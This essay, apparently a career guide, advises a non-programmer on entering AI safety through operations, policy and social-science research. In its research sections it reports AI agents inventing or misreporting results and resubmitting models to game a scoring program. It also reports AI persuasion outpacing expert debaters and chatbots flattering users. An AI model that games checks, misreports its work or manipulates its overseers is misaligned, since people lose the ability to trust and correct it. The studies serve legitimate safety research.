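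MIRI used to hold something like the second view. It says that until 2023 it had much more hope in alignment research, because the difficulties of agreeing on and enforcing a halt were so obvious. Its announcement of the change included a dissent from one staff member, who argued that research was MIRI's real strength and that influencing decision-makers at AI companies would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. MIRI later acknowledged that it was fairly new to communications and policy and was very likely making some mistakes.

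Events have made the first view easier to defend. This autumn MIRI pointed to calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and in October it updated a memo of Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance. But a call for a slowdown isn't an agreement, and a partial slowdown could do harm. One reader of the 2022 essay *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* commented that pressure might delay only the companies that care about public opinion, which may also be the ones that take alignment most seriously. Anyone thinking of joining a campaign for a pause should first look at how such campaigns have succeeded and failed.

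### Reasons to think alignment is tractable

In her *Asterisk* review of the book, Clara Collier objects that MIRI's story has hardly changed since 2008, although the technology is completely different. She argues that modern systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, so growing them rather than designing them might be a reason for hope. When a reader quoted the review under MIRI's fundraising post, a MIRI employee replied that the type of AI was never central to the argument. He thinks there are far more ways to build a very capable system that doesn't care about people than one that does, and that building one that does is harder when we don't understand how it works.

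Another objection came from a commenter on *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's case, who thought it relied heavily on AI going very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If researchers had three years to study near-human systems first, it would be much more complicated to work out whether AI would take over. They might learn a good deal from systems still too weak to do so.

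Together, these two objections make it hard to justify near-certainty of failure, though neither shows that alignment will be solved in time. Research progress is also difficult to forecast. Two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright reportedly said it was fifty years away. A one-in-five chance of extinction would be reason enough to want a halt, but a person would have to be nearly certain of failure to conclude that helping researchers is a waste of time, and the evidence doesn't support that much certainty.

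### Despair as a bad guide

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* argues that extreme pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people are tired of crises and have no choice but to ignore one they think is inevitable. The essay urges pessimists to be truthful without exaggerating, and to stop dismissing every proposal outside their own specialism. It recommends trying many approaches at once, including political, corporate and social ones.

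Several readers disagreed. One replied that a realistic view of the odds helps people choose between approaches, since persuading a researcher to drop a hopeless project lets her work on a better one. He suggested that trying everything might work if the problem is five times harder than we hope, but that people will need to be much more selective if it's a hundred thousand times harder.

Pessimism is useful when it leads someone to replace a plan with a better one. It has become a bad guide when they can no longer say what evidence would change their mind, or when they start to excuse lying or breaking the law on the grounds that nothing matters any more. Pessimism can also exhaust them, which helps nobody. The way pessimists talk to others can do harm too. One commenter on MIRI's change of strategy expected it to fail politically and to discourage people from doing technical research.

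### Options that survive a change of mind

Our schoolteacher has to choose without knowing which scenario is right, but she can at least check how each option would do if she were wrong.

| Option | If current methods are nearly enough | If alignment needs many more years | If nobody can align such systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting alignment research | Adds little | Valuable, if researchers get the time | Useful only as evidence of failure |
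| Supporting tests of dangerous behaviour | Shows which systems are safe to use | Shows what still needs fixing | Gives governments a reason to stop |
| Helping governments gain the ability to stop a project | A precaution they may never need | Can buy time | Necessary |
| Explaining the risks accurately | Helps people deal with misuse and automation | Builds support for sensible limits | Builds support for a ban |
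| Campaigning for an indefinite halt | Delays the benefits for little gain | Useful if the research continues | Necessary |

Testing keeps its value best when the outlook is poor. Anthropic's own plan relies on it in all three scenarios, because someone has to find out whether the safety methods work. Accurate explanation and the ability to stop a project keep their value nearly as well, though the ability to stop may go unused if a halt is politically impossible.

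Some political work is worth doing even if researchers solve alignment. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, another essay from 2022, imagines that someone solves alignment tomorrow but the solution makes training 10% more expensive. Companies may not adopt it unless somebody persuades or compels them. The essay also warns that a clumsy campaign can produce badly aimed bans full of loopholes, or safety committees that approve everything.

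Campaigning for an indefinite halt makes sense only if you believe that alignment is very hard and that governments are capable of agreeing to stop, which is a narrower set of beliefs than any other option requires. If alignment turns out to be easy, a halt would be a real loss, since even MIRI would regard it as an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Supporting research is a similar bet in the opposite direction, because it helps mainly if researchers finish in time or someone else gets them more time.

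The field needs some people to make each of those bets, and someone with an unusual advantage in one should probably make it. Our schoolteacher has no such advantage yet, so she would do better to start with testing, explanation or practical policy work. What she learns there would still be useful if she became more or less hopeful about alignment.

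## Jobs in AI safety organisations that need no machine-learning training

Our schoolteacher could do several jobs in AI safety organisations without learning to program. People disagree about how much employers need someone like her, and the answer depends a lot on the job.

### What the jobs consist of

Operations staff keep an organisation running. At 80,000 Hours, ten full-time people and a few part-timers look after HR, recruiting, finances, the office, and much of the fundraising and computer systems. In a small organisation one person may do most of that. This summer a training hub in Cambridge advertised for its first operations employee, at £40,000 to £65,000, to handle new participants, events, finance tracking and hiring. *Operations in AI safety*, an account of one year in such work, lists the top skills as prioritising, being consistent and never leaving a task undone. It recommends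 practising by organising things, related to AI or not, so our schoolteacher's conferences would count.

Programme managers run fellowships, courses and events. MATS's job advertisement *Program Manager* describes work that changes with the phase of the fellowship. The manager may run applications, then oversee assessments of the fellows, then analyse how the programme turned out. This is probably the closest of these jobs to running a school department.

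Recruiters find candidates, ask for referrals and design work tests, which are sample tasks from the job. Yordanos Asmare, who leads people operations at the research organisation FAR.AI, has a degree in English literature. According to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel announcement, she had spent more than a decade on hiring and operations at startups, venture capital firms and charities.

Communications staff explain the work to outsiders. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, the Center for AI Safety advertised for an editor and a head of public engagement. Employers told BlueDot that they wanted communications leads who had made good material for a specific audience and managed large budgets.

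Policy staff write memos and briefings, meet officials and try to get proposals to the right people. People who hire for these jobs told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how governments make policy. Much of this can't be learned from reading, so a former legislative aide may have an advantage over a programmer. Some jobs also require a particular citizenship, or a move to Washington or Brussels.

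A chief of staff supports a senior leader and takes on whatever that leader can't get to. The title can cover very different jobs, and one commenter on an applicant's story had seen chiefs of staff who shaped strategy and others who were essentially administrative assistants. Some small organisations also advertise a single job that covers every unmet need, so an applicant should ask what the last person in the post spent their time on and what that person could decide alone.

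### Research management

Research managers help researchers finish good work, usually without directing the research themselves. MATS's *Research Manager* describes the job as talking to fellows and their mentors, finding out what each project needs, commenting on papers and making sure each project has a solid plan for completion. *About my job*, a description of the same post, adds suggesting experiments, coaching fellows on their careers, running mock interviews and introducing fellows to collaborators. Managers' strengths vary so much that MATS staff have compared the job to a role-playing game in which each player has 15 skill points to divide among abilities.

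*Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* describes research management as a people-centred role and prefers the name "research coach" for the usual job at MATS. It argues that a manager mainly has to enjoy helping others. Managers don't need to want to do research themselves, though it isn't a problem if they do, and newcomers can learn about AI safety and project management later.

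Employers differ on whether someone without a research background can work as a research manager. In 2025 MATS invited applications from project managers in technology, people managers with technical or governance backgrounds, and science communicators. Another fellowship, in its advertisement *Research Manager, AI Safety*, sought people with research experience in technical work or in governance and policy. In interviews with AI safety organisations earlier this year, one person thought a strong project manager would struggle without some research context, while another thought a newcomer could pick it up in weeks and that seniority mattered more.

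Our schoolteacher could run the weekly meetings, notice when someone was stuck and improve a confusing draft, but she couldn't tell a fellow that their experiment measured the wrong thing. This limitation may be acceptable if every fellow also has an expert mentor, particularly if she works with the governance fellows, but it would be bad if she were the only supervisor.

If a non-specialist can do the job of research manager, it may be unusually valuable. MATS found that a lack of senior people to supervise juniors is the main thing holding back technical organisations, since each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before quality falls. A research manager who takes over the coaching and planning might free a mentor to take on another fellow.

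### Hard and soft operations

In April, when Kairos and Constellation announced their residency for generalists, they divided operations work into "hard" and "soft". Hard operations covers finance, law, HR and similar specialisms. Employers can usually hire experienced professionals from outside the field for these jobs. Soft operations includes programme management, talent management and general project work, for which employers want people who know the field's problems, organisations and disagreements.

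A programme manager may have to decide which applicants to admit and which research areas to expand. Someone who thinks AI safety is mostly about stopping chatbots from being rude could run the programme efficiently but admit the wrong people. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* adds that managers, unlike researchers, can't easily point to work that shows their judgement about the field. The best candidates are also often well into their careers, with less time for reading, courses and meeting people.

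Someone who does soft operations at a think tank covering dozens of subjects criticised this emphasis on context in a reply to the April announcement. She said that a really good manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks, and that management skills are much harder to teach. One of the people behind the announcement answered that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and that newcomers tend to get them wrong. In his experience it can take months to learn enough, and some people never do. He accepted that larger organisations have more specialised posts that need less context.

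They may both be right about the organisations they know. A few weeks of learning is probably enough for our schoolteacher if her manager would make the strategic decisions, but she needs more if she would decide whom to admit and what to teach them. She can judge how much she needs better from the size of the organisation and the decisions she would make in the post than from the job title.

Employers also disagree about how much knowledge of AI safety is enough. Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 people running AI safety organisations, and Barnes (2025) reported the results in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. Several respondents thought that, outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. BlueDot's course takes 30 hours. But *Scaling organisations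 making AI go well* describes a good candidate for senior posts as someone with deep knowledge of AI safety, which takes much longer than 30 hours to acquire.

Lack of context can end an otherwise strong application early. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, from April 2025, argues that it is the least obvious reason employers reject people with the right skills. It is much less of a concern for an experienced accountant than for an experienced project manager.

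### What employers advertise and what they say they lack

The broadest evidence on demand comes from 3,654 AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. Its staff tag each job with the main skills it needs, and many jobs have more than one tag. The research tag appears on 43% of the jobs, policy on 24%, operations on 19%, management on 14% and outreach on 7%. The operations figure is too high because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. A rough correction lowers it to about 15%.

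A finance manager may need less context than a programme manager but will find far fewer openings. Finance and law each appear on only about 1% of job postings, with 43 finance postings in three years. Policy jobs are more common, but nearly half also call for research skills.

Leadership jobs look more promising for non-specialists. Of 349 such postings, 52% had the management tag and only 9% had the research tag. The type of employer matters too. Among postings from non-governmental organisations, 21% listed outreach. Of the 645 postings from large AI companies, nearly half listed information security and only 42 listed operations.

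The count misses jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many senior ones. The tags also leave out secondary requirements, so a director's job without a research tag may still require some technical knowledge. An advertisement doesn't show whether the employer had trouble filling the post, so the evidence for that comes from asking employers.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They reported growing demand for "Amplifiers", MATS's word for people who support research, manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action. They complained more about the shortage of senior researchers. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical work.

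The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey had particular trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew the field. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. Barnes doesn't report how many leaders named each group, so it's unclear how widespread each shortage was.

BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers, who most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They didn't insist on years of experience in AI safety, and a strong record on similar projects elsewhere could make up for the lack of it. BlueDot's example profiles combine what several employers said, so no single employer necessarily wants everything in a profile.

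Kairos and Constellation say that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas non-research posts attract hundreds of applications but often only 0 to 5 from people who meet the core requirements. They base this on their own hiring and on anecdotes from organisations they don't name. The claim mainly concerns soft operations and similar work that needs more context than a BlueDot course provides, so it isn't evidence of how hard it is to hire an accountant.

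Almost all of this evidence comes from organisations that train or advise newcomers, and BlueDot ends its account of what employers want by recommending its own course. MATS's report is somewhat more credible because MATS trains junior researchers and still found that employers can't absorb many of them. The 0-to-5 figure calls for more caution because it supports the case for the programme that Kairos and Constellation were announcing, and nobody outside those organisations has checked it.

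### How much research an operations hire adds

80,000 Hours says a great operator can multiply the output of an entire team. An example with invented numbers shows when that could be true.

Suppose ten researchers each lose 15% of their time to administration, so together they do 8.5 researcher-years of work a year. An operations hire then takes on 80% of the administration.

| Choice | Research done per year | Gain |
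|---|---|---|
| No new staff | 8.5 | |
| An eleventh researcher, who also loses 15% | 9.35 | 0.85 |
| An operations hire | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| A second operations hire, who takes over 80% of what is left | 9.94 | 0.24 |

If salaries are equal, the first operations hire adds more than another researcher if she recovers at least 57% of the lost research time. In a team of seven, she would add the equivalent of 0.84 researchers, so hiring another researcher would be just as good. A second operations hire would be a poor use of money in either case.

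A gain of 1.2 is worth having, but it raises the team's output by only 14%. To multiply that output, an operator has to help the organisation grow. Suppose it has money for five more researchers but nobody to recruit them, pay them or find them desks. A head of operations who gets them started a year earlier adds more than four researcher-years, though she shares the credit with the funder and the researchers' supervisors. If nobody has time to supervise them, she can't produce that gain, however good she is.

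The schoolteacher's counterfactual impact is also smaller than the value of the post. If the runner-up would have recovered 60% of the lost time, hiring her instead adds 0.3 researcher-years a year. If the post would otherwise have stood empty for six months, she adds 0.6 researcher-years. Her taking the job therefore adds more when there is a shortage of suitable candidates.

After a few months, she can ask the researchers whether they spend less time on administration. If they don't, or if she mostly does chores nobody would have missed, she isn't adding much. The example assumes that more research is useful. If she doubts that alignment research will succeed in time, she should do the same calculation for an organisation that works on policy or tests AI systems.

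### Is there a shortage of generalists?

Kairos and Constellation say there is a shortage that junior people can help fill. In their experience, motivated beginners learn fast enough to be useful even if very capable AI is less than three years away.

Several people at the organisations interviewed earlier this year said they had plenty of keen juniors but lacked senior professionals, whose judgement takes years to acquire. One organisation hired a senior professional with no experience in the field to deal with outside institutions, and that person made a large difference. BlueDot's hiring managers also lean towards senior candidates, since they want people who need little supervision. But a leader at a small research organisation reported no serious shortage, having filled its latest operations post through a referral.

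Some of the disagreement arises because people have different jobs in mind. A capable graduate can soon run events and look after participants, but probably can't take charge of operations at an organisation growing from 20 people to 60. For senior posts, employers say they often have to choose between junior candidates who know the field and experienced ones who don't.

Many applicants blame employers for the difficulty of getting hired. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some career changers had met employers who would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person.

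Some of the screening seems to test the wrong things. Five people involved in hiring described questions that were supposed to be about values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or whether they used the right vocabulary. A woman who had worked in public health for more than twenty years said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although her job had constantly required her to make decisions with too little information.

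*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field. Marais, a freelance web designer, redesigned one AI safety organisation's website and part of another's without pay. When she wrote, she had promising leads but no contract. One reader replied that if demand for generalists were really huge, people wouldn't need to do months of unpaid work to get a job. He thought the field should at least say that it needs highly skilled generalists. A hiring manager in the same discussion asked how to say that in a job advertisement, because "senior" suggests a long career but he wants ability.

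These accounts have their own bias. Most of the career changers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* came forward after reading an article about the gap, and people who got a job quickly had less reason to come forward. The two interviewers had been trying to enter the field themselves. Employers also have good reasons to distrust a strong CV. One found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. That supports testing applicants properly, but also suggests that employers who sort applicants by CV are rejecting some good ones.

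The 20 promising candidates and the 0 to 5 qualified ones could easily come from the same pool of applications. The hiring manager was describing people who seemed good enough to go to the next stage, while Kairos and Constellation counted only those who also had enough context and commitment to the mission. Nobody knows how many of the people in between could do the job, because employers rarely hire them.

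Caution about hiring can be reasonable, but it delays the help a new employee would give. In the invented example, suppose the employer can hire a doubtful candidate now or wait six months for someone sure to be good. If the doubtful candidate works out, hiring her now gains 0.6 researcher-years. If she doesn't, suppose she frees no time and wastes 5% of everyone else's for six months before leaving, a loss of 0.25 researcher-years. Hiring her is worth the risk if she is more than about 29% likely to succeed. A programme manager who admitted the wrong fellows could do much more damage, so there is a stronger case for taking a risk on a bookkeeper than on someone who sets the direction of a programme.

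An employer that can't find anyone could also pay more, or hire someone with less knowledge of the field and train them. BlueDot says that most of these organisations have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies. So the shortage is at least partly of people who meet demanding requirements and will accept the salary on offer.

AI safety organisations are probably short of people who can already run things well and also understand the field. The evidence for a general shortage of organised, willing people is weak, and the number of applications counts against it. Our schoolteacher is better placed than most beginners because she already has the experience that takes years to acquire. She still needs knowledge of the field and an employer who can see that running a school department is relevant.

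### What employers expect automation to do

Like Todd, the organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer junior staff, though their forecast is about technical work over the next two to five years. They expect to place more value on strategic judgement, dealing with people and directing AI systems. They reason partly from software, where senior engineers notice when AI has designed something badly, while juniors often accept the design and build on it. A newcomer to finance might accept a faulty budget in the same way, although MATS's interviews were mostly about technical jobs. Forecasts of this kind have little track record yet. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, but its broad categories still seemed sound.

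Some operations staff already build their own tools. *If nothing off the shelf works, consider just building it* describes AI agents that can work across a person's spreadsheets, messages and email. It says this year's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were the first models that seemed able to finish a complex build. The Cambridge hub wanted its first operations hire to set up automated systems using AI as well as keep things running.

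If software halved the administrative work in the invented example before anyone was hired, an operations hire would add only 0.6 researcher-years, compared with about 0.93 for another researcher. The operations hire would become the better choice only once the team had 16 researchers. Small organisations might therefore stop hiring people whose main job is to save researchers time.

Other employers can imagine needing more operations staff. Forethought, a research organisation, says in *Operations Associate / Manager* that it may one day spend far more on computing for automated research, which would require much more infrastructure. Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. If so, an organisation might have fewer researchers but still need people to sign contracts, control spending and negotiate with governments.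 Both employers were recruiting at the time, so they had a reason to make the prospects for such jobs sound good.

Scheduling, expense claims and routine correspondence look like the riskiest tasks to build a job around. Choosing fellows, settling disputes and taking responsibility for a budget should last longer, because they depend on trust and on knowing the people involved. Employers also want the most experience and context for these tasks, so an entry-level job is useful to our schoolteacher mainly if it lets her do some of them early.

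## Contributing to research without machine-learning training

Most alignment research is closed to our schoolteacher, and she has probably assumed that all of it is. But some of the open questions are about people, and a researcher can study people without knowing how to train an AI system.

### The 2019 case for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made this argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Companies train AI systems partly on people's ratings, so errors in those ratings can end up in the system. Irving and Askell were most interested in debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, but they didn't know whether people judge well enough for it to work. They suspected that debate corrects a judge's biases if the judge is strong enough and amplifies them otherwise.

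The AI systems of 2019 couldn't hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both the debaters and the judge. In one trial game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge didn't. One debater lied about which animal it was. Both could draw rectangles on the image and make claims about what was inside them, and at the end each revealed a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could ruin the experiment by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people struggle to lie quickly and an AI might not.

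Another debate concerned a question from theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Social scientists, unlike most machine-learning researchers, know how to design experiments that avoid such flaws.

Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists, but few jobs followed. *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* gives the view of a cognitive scientist who matched the kind of person they wanted almost exactly, with a doctorate and experience running experiments on thousands of people. After looking for several years, the cognitive scientist guessed that there were zero to two such jobs a year. An applicant for one at DeepMind reported that the early interviews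 covered neural networks and coding but not human experiments. The cognitive scientist thought the title of Irving and Askell's 2019 paper had misled people, because an economist with a master's degree who had never programmed wouldn't find a job like this.

Part of the British government has since taken up the idea. Irving became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests AI systems and funds research. In October 2025 he gave the keynote at a conference meant to bring experts from other fields into alignment, according to *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*. *AI alignment is a human problem*, which he wrote with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five weak points in human supervision. People's judgements are biased, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they are poor at imagining what would have happened otherwise, and they can't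 check work beyond their expertise.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research it would like to see, reports that dishonest debaters in earlier experiments with people could win by using ambiguous language or making arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. A form of cross-examination seemed to help with the ambiguity, but more recent experiments haven't used it, so UK AISI wants someone to test it again. It also wants to know whether judges do better if they discuss a case before rating it, or if confident judges' ratings count for more. Anyone who has standardised exam marking across a school has dealt with a version of this problem.

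A psychologist who already runs experiments could start on such questions within months by joining an existing team. Our schoolteacher would need a collaborator who knows statistics, though she could help write the tasks and train the judges. A call for help may not come with a paid job for either of them. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris and others acknowledge that cognitive science has so far had "a limited role" in how companies develop the leading systems.

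### An experiment that needed champion debaters

Irving and Askell worried that a debater might win by being persuasive rather than right. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders. Earlier work had suggested that AI could match ordinary people at persuasion, so the new study had to recruit experts.

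Participants in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale of 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000.

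| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers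 at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The result is worrying for alignment because an AI could change the minds of the people who are supposed to check its work. It also suggests that limiting the length of AI arguments might protect human judges. The experiment measured changes of opinion, not whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so that question still needs to be studied. All the conversations were in text, and a human canvasser might be more persuasive in person.

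### What other disciplines can offer

Writing expert test questions is the easiest research task to start. A nurse or a chemist writes questions that a system can't answer by guessing or copying, along with a marking scheme that separates harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Other experts then take the same test under the same conditions. Without this human baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is impressive. AI companies, testing organisations and governments use the results to judge what a system can do. The work is often piecework, and an expert may be able to start within days, but the questions go out of date as systems improve. It is a poor use of an expert's time if the test's owner can't say what decision the score will affect.

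Legal and policy researchers turn general demands into rules that officials could enforce. A law requiring companies to test their models must specify who does the testing, what counts as failure and what happens next. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, told agencies to produce guidance on auditing dangerous abilities but left much of that detail to them. Regulators, legislators' staff and people drafting treaties need such work. A lawyer can start with a problem close to her specialism, such as liability or whistleblowing, whereas our schoolteacher would need a year or more to become useful on most of these questions. The cognitive scientist who looked for experimental jobs thought governance research had room for few people and practical policy jobs for more.

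Forecasters estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, or how governments will respond, so that funders and planners can prepare. Irving and Askell cite a forecasting project in which some amateurs, known as superforecasters, predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Anyone can start today on a public forecasting site. But superforecasters' recent errors about AI suggest that general forecasting skill isn't enough. A track record also takes time to build, so someone who expects AGI soon should choose questions that will be settled within three months.

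Philosophers work on what an aligned system should be aligned with. Irving and Askell consider defining a person's values as the answers they would give with full knowledge, unlimited time and their biases removed, but it isn't clear that real people have such answers. The workshop proposal adds that talking to AI systems may change the values the systems are meant to be aligned with. People who write companies' rules for model behavior could use this work, as could evaluators who must decide whether a misleading statement counts as a lie. A philosopher should be able to name a decision that her argument would change, since otherwise she could spend years refining it without helping anyone.

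Historians of technology can check the historical claims that others rely on, such as Todd's argument about bank tellers or the claim that governments have controlled dangerous technologies before. A historian could study how inspectors gained access to weapons sites and what that implies for inspecting data centres, which would help anyone drafting an agreement like MIRI's. Employers are unlikely to advertise for a historian, so she would probably have to apply as a policy researcher or offer a specific study to people already working on treaties.

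### What AI agents can do in research

Someone who can't program can now ask an AI agent to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. Two studies from this summer give some idea of how well that would work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personality traits of language models and the other about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and time on powerful chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

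The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to repair a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the experts' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work. Both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

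Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work they were marking. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which they disclose. The result is more convincing because another company's model failed in similar ways when it was tested on one of the questions. The conclusion may not hold for long, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

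In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got a much better result on a different kind of task. They studied ten known faults with existing tests, including deception and flattery. Five agents at a time tried to reduce a fault by retraining a small model, and a separate program scored every attempt. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average search of 6.4 hours.

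The comparison favored the agents. They could try something, see the score and improve it, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In a second experiment, which matters more to an outsider, they started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well. If ideas from experienced researchers didn't help, a beginner's ideas probably won't either.

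Chen and Kirchner have ties to Anthropic, whose model did the research, so each team found roughly what one might have expected. But the results don't conflict, because agents do well when a program can score every attempt and badly when somebody has to judge whether the evidence answers the question.

### Why amateur research with AI often fails

An amateur working alone gets very little feedback. A doctoral student has a supervisor who asks after a week why she is taking a particular measurement, but someone working with a chatbot in the evenings may spend three months on a question that another researcher settled years ago or that her data can't answer.

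She also can't see many of the errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, warns that alignment research done by AI could look compelling and still contain critical mistakes that nobody detects, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. That warning concerns large research programmes run by experts. An amateur is worse placed, since she may not be able to read the code. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, assistant agents invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had been instructed to check their work and caught every case, but an amateur may not know to give that instruction.

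Chatbots also tend to tell people what they want to hear. The agents in that study had several AI reviewers, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which recommended accepting early drafts, although the others were far more critical. When the agents did respond to criticism, they mostly added caveats to a bad paper and continued. A person who has spent her holidays on a project will find it even harder to listen to the harshest reviewer. UK AISI reported in April that the phrasing of a user's input affects how much a model flatters them. She should therefore ask an open question about a result, without mentioning that it is hers or that she is excited about it.

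Forums have had to filter out the resulting papers. Moderators at LessWrong, where many alignment researchers post, screen new members' first posts and tend to reject those that seem to be written by a language model. In 2025 the moderators told people who write with AI not to include anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. This is reasonable, because a chatbot can produce a long paper in minutes and an expert may need a day to find the mistake in it. But rejected authors seldom get a detailed explanation, so they can't rely on a forum to learn what is wrong with their work.

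### Checks that expose a bad result early

The cheapest checks come before the experiment.

1. She writes down what she expects to find and what result would show that she is wrong. Chen and colleagues made their agents fix a description of each method before seeing its score, so that they couldn't change the story afterwards.
2. She looks for the closest existing work and opens the papers herself, since a chatbot may misdescribe them or make them up.
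3. She compares her method with something trivial, such as simply instructing the model to be honest.
4. She reads fifty of the model's answers. She may find, for example, that the scoring program has been counting every refusal to answer as honesty.
5. She repeats the experiment from scratch, and then tries it on a test that neither she nor the AI has used before.
6. She gives the code and the write-up to an AI in a new conversation and asks where they differ.
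7. She sends one page to somebody who has published on the question and asks what would make the result worthless.

Repeating an experiment is useful because it filters out most false successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she and an agent try 100 ideas, of which five work. Her test detects a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. She will get about four real successes and nearly five false ones, so more than half of what passes is false. If she repeats the test once on each idea that passed, about 3.2 real successes and 0.24 false ones will pass again, so a result that passes twice is about 93% likely to be real. The agents in Chen's study did not always apply this discipline. Of the 39 attempts that the researchers classed as cheating, 26 were resubmissions of the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

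Repeating a test won't help if it measures the wrong thing, because it will go wrong in the same way every time. The fourth and seventh checks are the most likely to catch that. The first four fit into a weekend, and if she can't complete the first one, she doesn't yet have a research question. She should also stop if each round of criticism leaves her with a narrower claim and more caveats, as happened to both agents.

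### Whether AI has lowered the bar

AI has made it easier to produce something that looks like research. A few years ago our schoolteacher couldn't have run an experiment on a language model, but now she could run one this week. Doing so is a good way to learn, and it may help her talk to researchers even if the result is worthless.

The employers MATS interviewed nevertheless expect to want fewer juniors and more judgement, and the two studies suggest they are right. Working code used to be decent evidence that an applicant could do research, but it is much weaker evidence now that an agent could have written it. If a program can score the work, a non-specialist is competing with agents that cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If the work needs judgement about what to test and when to give up, the agents are bad at it, but she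 is a beginner. AI has therefore made it easier to take part in technical research but probably harder to be useful.

A non-specialist has a better chance with problems that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests while agents search for methods, and they note that agents have nothing to work on when a fault has no test. For example, a teacher might notice that an AI tutor reports progress her pupils haven't made. She could collect thirty examples, write a marking scheme, and have two colleagues mark the examples separately to see how often they agree. If they mostly agree, she can offer the examples and marking scheme to an organisation that tests AI systems. This would take a few weeks of evenings and wouldn't require training a model. If they don't, she should fix the marking scheme before showing it to anyone.

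## Getting hired within months, and deciding when to stop

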